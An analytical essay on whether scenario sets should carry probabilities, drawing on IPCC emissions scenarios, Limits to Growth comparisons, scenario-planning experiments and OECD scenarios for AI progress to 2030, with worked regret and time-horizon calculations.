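In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and gave none of them a probability. The next year it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was. He argued that if the experts didn't tell them, they would make their own guesses, which would probably be worse.

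Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices. Scientists can't repeat the twenty-first century to see how often each path occurs, so any probabilities would be subjective, and readers might mistake them for knowledge that nobody had.

Their reply shows why the probabilities would be rough, but people still use probabilities implicitly when none are given. One of the four families contained 17 of the 40 scenarios. Someone who treated all the scenarios as equally likely would give that family a probability of 43%, and someone who treated the families as equally likely would give it 25%, in both cases without using any evidence about emissions.

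A later high-emissions pathway, RCP8.5, had a similar problem. Many researchers treated it as "business as usual", although it came without a probability. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading because the pathway would generally require coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century. Other researchers replied that total emissions up to then had stayed close to the pathway. Both can be right, because a pathway can match past emissions and still be unlikely to match emissions through 2100.

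Most recent sets of AI scenarios follow the IPCC's practice of not assigning probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but preferred readers to think about each possibility. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives four scenarios and no probabilities. But it also reports that the experts consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the middle two, which helps readers judge likelihood. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German set, looks only 36 months ahead, and the accompanying study includes probability assessments.

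A probability makes more sense for a broad class of scenarios, such as "progress slows before 2030", than for a single detailed story. The class needs a clear boundary, and some probability has to remain for everything the set leaves out. Planners often don't need a precise figure. If a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss in only one scenario, it pays for itself on average when that scenario is more than 10% likely. A planner who can only narrow the probability to between 15% and 40% therefore knows enough to decide.

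### Plausible, not probable

Many scenario planners use plausibility as their standard instead. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe an approach developed at Oxford in which a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Planners first look for the "ghost scenario", the future an organization's leaders assume without saying so, and then write other plausible futures that challenge it. At Unum, an insurer in Britain, the ghost scenario mostly continued existing trends, with AI moderately disrupting jobs. The alternatives varied in how far AI replaced workers and how much the government intervened.

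This makes sense when the aim is to get leaders to notice an assumption. A probable scenario may be close to what they already believe, so it would do little to challenge them.

But plausibility is hard to check. It has no equivalent of the Brier score, so two readers may never resolve a disagreement about it. People also tend to find a story more convincing when it has more detail, although each added detail makes it less likely. And readers judge plausibility by what they already believe, which scenarios are supposed to help them question.

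Historical parallels don't help much in judging which scenario is likely. Hobbs and colleagues compare a halt in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960, and an acceleration to the falling cost of DNA sequencing. But the history of technology has examples of almost every pattern, so finding a precedent for one doesn't show that AI will follow it.

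Applying the standard also involves judging probability, because a team that discards a future as implausible has decided that it is too unlikely to consider. The team would be more open if it stated a rough probability threshold, such as 1%, and listed the discarded futures so that others could object.

### What the experiments found

Controlled experiments offer some evidence that scenarios change how people think. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, that is probably an improvement. He argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a vivid story makes a neglected possibility seem more likely.

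Wider ranges aren't always better, though. Widening someone's 80% ranges helps if they contain the truth only half the time, but makes the forecasts less informative if they already contain it 80% of the time. Researchers would have to compare the ranges with outcomes to know which is the case.

In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested whether scenario planning reduces the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. Management students who went through a full scenario process were less affected by framing, and the process also improved their scores for decision quality. But this was a classroom exercise, so no later outcome could show whether their decisions worked.

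In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported on people with more at stake: transport professionals who judged long-range investments before and after considering scenarios. The professionals came to favour an investment more if it did well in a scenario and less if it did badly. Seeing several scenarios didn't make them less confident overall, but it moved them towards more flexible options.

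The students' ranges widened but the professionals' confidence didn't fall, perhaps because experts have firmer views, or because a range and a confidence rating measure different things. The shift towards flexibility seems the most useful finding for planners. It also carries a risk, because a scenario that makes a project look good raises support for the project even if the scenario is unlikely.

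Company cases add little to this. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, managers listed 15 assumptions and built about six futures that challenged them. One led the managers to consider how climate change could affect their crops, when before they had mostly thought about cutting emissions. Ramirez and colleagues report the case favourably, but two of the four authors work for the companies they describe, and nobody knows what Fazer would have decided without the exercise. Even if scenarios improve planning, that doesn't mean they predict accurately. In Mullins's study, only 30% of forecasts from gaming and scenarios succeeded.

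### Why several "Limits to Growth" scenarios fitted

The scenario set tested over the longest period comes from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the "standard run", growth continues into the twenty-first century until resources become too scarce, and then industrial output and population fall. Other runs assumed better technology or a deliberate end to growth.

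In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared three of the runs with thirty years of data. Only the standard run fitted well, which looked like strong support for a forecast of collapse.

Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison made the result less clear. Herrington used ten variables and four scenarios from a newer version of the model. Two scenarios fit the data most closely. One assumes twice the original resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes very rapid technological progress and leads to a much milder decline. The scenarios had only just begun to diverge, so fifty years of data couldn't show which future was coming.

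The reason is partly arithmetic. Imagine a mineral that would last 250 years at today's rate of use, but whose use grows by 4% a year. It would run out after 61 years, or after 78 if there were twice as much. After the first thirty years, people would have used 22% of the smaller stock or 11% of the larger one, and shortages need not have slowed their use in either case. The size of the stock determines when growth ends but has little effect on the early data.

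The scenarios also came from the same model and started from the same past. The good fit was evidence against worlds in which growth had already stopped, and showed that the model could reproduce several decades of growth. It was weak evidence for the collapse, the part people argue about. Both comparisons also had to use stand-ins for some quantities, such as carbon dioxide for pollution.

### Four paths for AI to 2030

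Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios for the OECD range from AI that stays near its 2025 level to AI that matches or beats people at most or all abilities. Hobbs and colleagues based them on interviews, published research and extended trends. The trends are in time horizons at 50% success, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 137 minutes on software tasks, and horizons had been doubling every seven months.

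Each scenario applies a different rule to that trend. The last column shows how long each rule would take to get from 137 minutes to 12 hours, if the first doubling took seven months:

| Scenario | Rule for time horizons | Months to reach 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then no change | Never |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 21 |
| Progress continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 17 |
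| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 16 |

The three growing scenarios differ by only five months at this point, much as the "Limits to Growth" scenarios stayed close together for decades. None of the three fit what happened next. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, puts the horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper and only about six months after GPT-5's release.

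On this measure, the set was too narrow at the fast end. The stalling scenario had assumed a ceiling of about four hours for software tasks, and AI had passed it. Some of the jump may come from changes in METR's tests, and Hobbs and colleagues treat the trend as only one of several inputs. They call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. If each doubling took 30% less time, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034.

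The Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario also doesn't seem to match events. In it, a shortage of data and investment has flattened AI progress by late 2026. Yet time horizons were rising fast early that year, and in June the Government Office for Science reported early signs that they could reach weeks-long tasks. Progress could still level off in 2027 or later, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that any of their paths could unfold on a different timescale. That is reasonable advice for planners, but if a scenario's dates can always move, no evidence can count against it. So its makers should say when they would withdraw it. The Government Office for Science's newer set has already dropped the flat path, and AI keeps improving even in its slowest scenarios.

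### Finding a plan that holds up

If a set exists to improve plans, one test is whether it helps people find a plan that works reasonably well across its scenarios. Suppose a government is choosing between three policies, and its analysts estimate the total cost of each, including any harm from AI, in billions of dollars:

| Policy | AI stalls | AI continues | AI accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
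| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Build capacity to test AI | 20 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Impose strict rules now | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

A policy's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that scenario. For example, if AI accelerates, waiting costs 100 and the best policy, strict rules, costs 20, so waiting has a regret of 80. Building capacity is the most robust choice here because its largest regret across the scenarios is smaller than that of any other policy.

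The analysts' judgment about which futures are plausible can determine which policy looks best. If they leave out acceleration, the largest regret from waiting falls to 15, and waiting becomes the best choice.

The best choice can also depend on how likely each scenario is. Building capacity has the lowest average cost when the chance that AI accelerates is between about 5% and 37%, if the remaining probability is split equally between stalling and continuing. Waiting has the lowest average cost below that range, and strict rules have the lowest above it. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, accepts that probabilities can matter. A strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most will work only in some, so choosing one requires judging which scenarios are more likely.

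Sarma and colleagues divide policies in a similar way. International forums, technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can use the fear of being unprepared to justify almost any amount of precaution, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Regret calculations can help only if they include the losses from overreacting, such as useful research that nobody does.

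To judge a set of scenarios by its use, an organization needs to record its plan before the exercise. It can then see what the scenarios changed and, some years later, whether the changes helped. The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used its first set, and that demand is regular. That shows officials find the scenarios useful, but not that policies improved.

Whether managers use scenarios also depends on what happens after the workshop. Fazer found that managers easily put scenarios aside unless the scenarios are part of the normal strategy process, so it required each of its businesses to discuss them.

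### Did anyone notice the signposts?

A signpost is an observation, chosen in advance, that would make one scenario more likely than another. A good signpost is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in the others, and it appears early enough for people to act. The table of OECD scenarios shows how hard it can be to find one, because a time horizon of 12 hours after 17 months would have given almost no evidence about whether progress was accelerating.

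Signposts can also become hard to measure as AI improves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A single doubling from 12 hours would exceed that limit. Someone who chose a month-long time horizon as a sign of acceleration would need a new way to measure it before AI reached that point.

Someone also has to keep checking new developments against the scenarios. The appliedAI Institute uses AI to find relevant news for its scenarios and has experts check the results, but it warns that the system may miss or misread developments. An evaluator could test this kind of monitoring by comparing when each event happened, when the monitors noticed it, and when anyone changed a plan in response.

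Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own. But they caution against triggers that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and tests that its makers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because people can't know in advance how much a milestone will matter.

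Another possible reason policy didn't change is that nobody had promised to do anything. A government could commit to a public review within, say, sixty days of a trigger, without deciding the outcome in advance. Officials could still use their judgment, but it would be obvious if they had ignored the trigger.

### When a forecast becomes a scenario

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. In the same way, officials could use a forecast of AGI by 2030 to work out what they would need to have ready. The scenarios most worth preparing for are plausible, would have large consequences, and are ones the government is not ready for.

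This is sensible advice for someone who has to act before the experts agree. It also keeps planners from treating the difference between 2029 and 2031 as important when both dates call for the same preparations.

Treating a forecast as a scenario can excuse it from being tested. Someone who says in 2026 that AGI will probably arrive by 2028 has made a claim that can turn out to be wrong. If it does, they can say in 2029 that it was only a scenario to help people think. Forecasters could then gain attention and influence from bold claims without damaging their record, and planners would find it harder to know whose scenarios deserve money and time.

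Sarma and colleagues also want independent groups to check influential forecasting models against outcomes, and tournaments to score forecasters on shorter-range questions. A forecast can be used both to prepare for a risk and to test the forecaster, as long as its original date, probability and resolution criteria stay on record. An agency can keep preparing for early AGI after a forecast of it has failed, since the risk may still justify the cost. But it should give that forecaster's next date less weight when deciding how much to spend.
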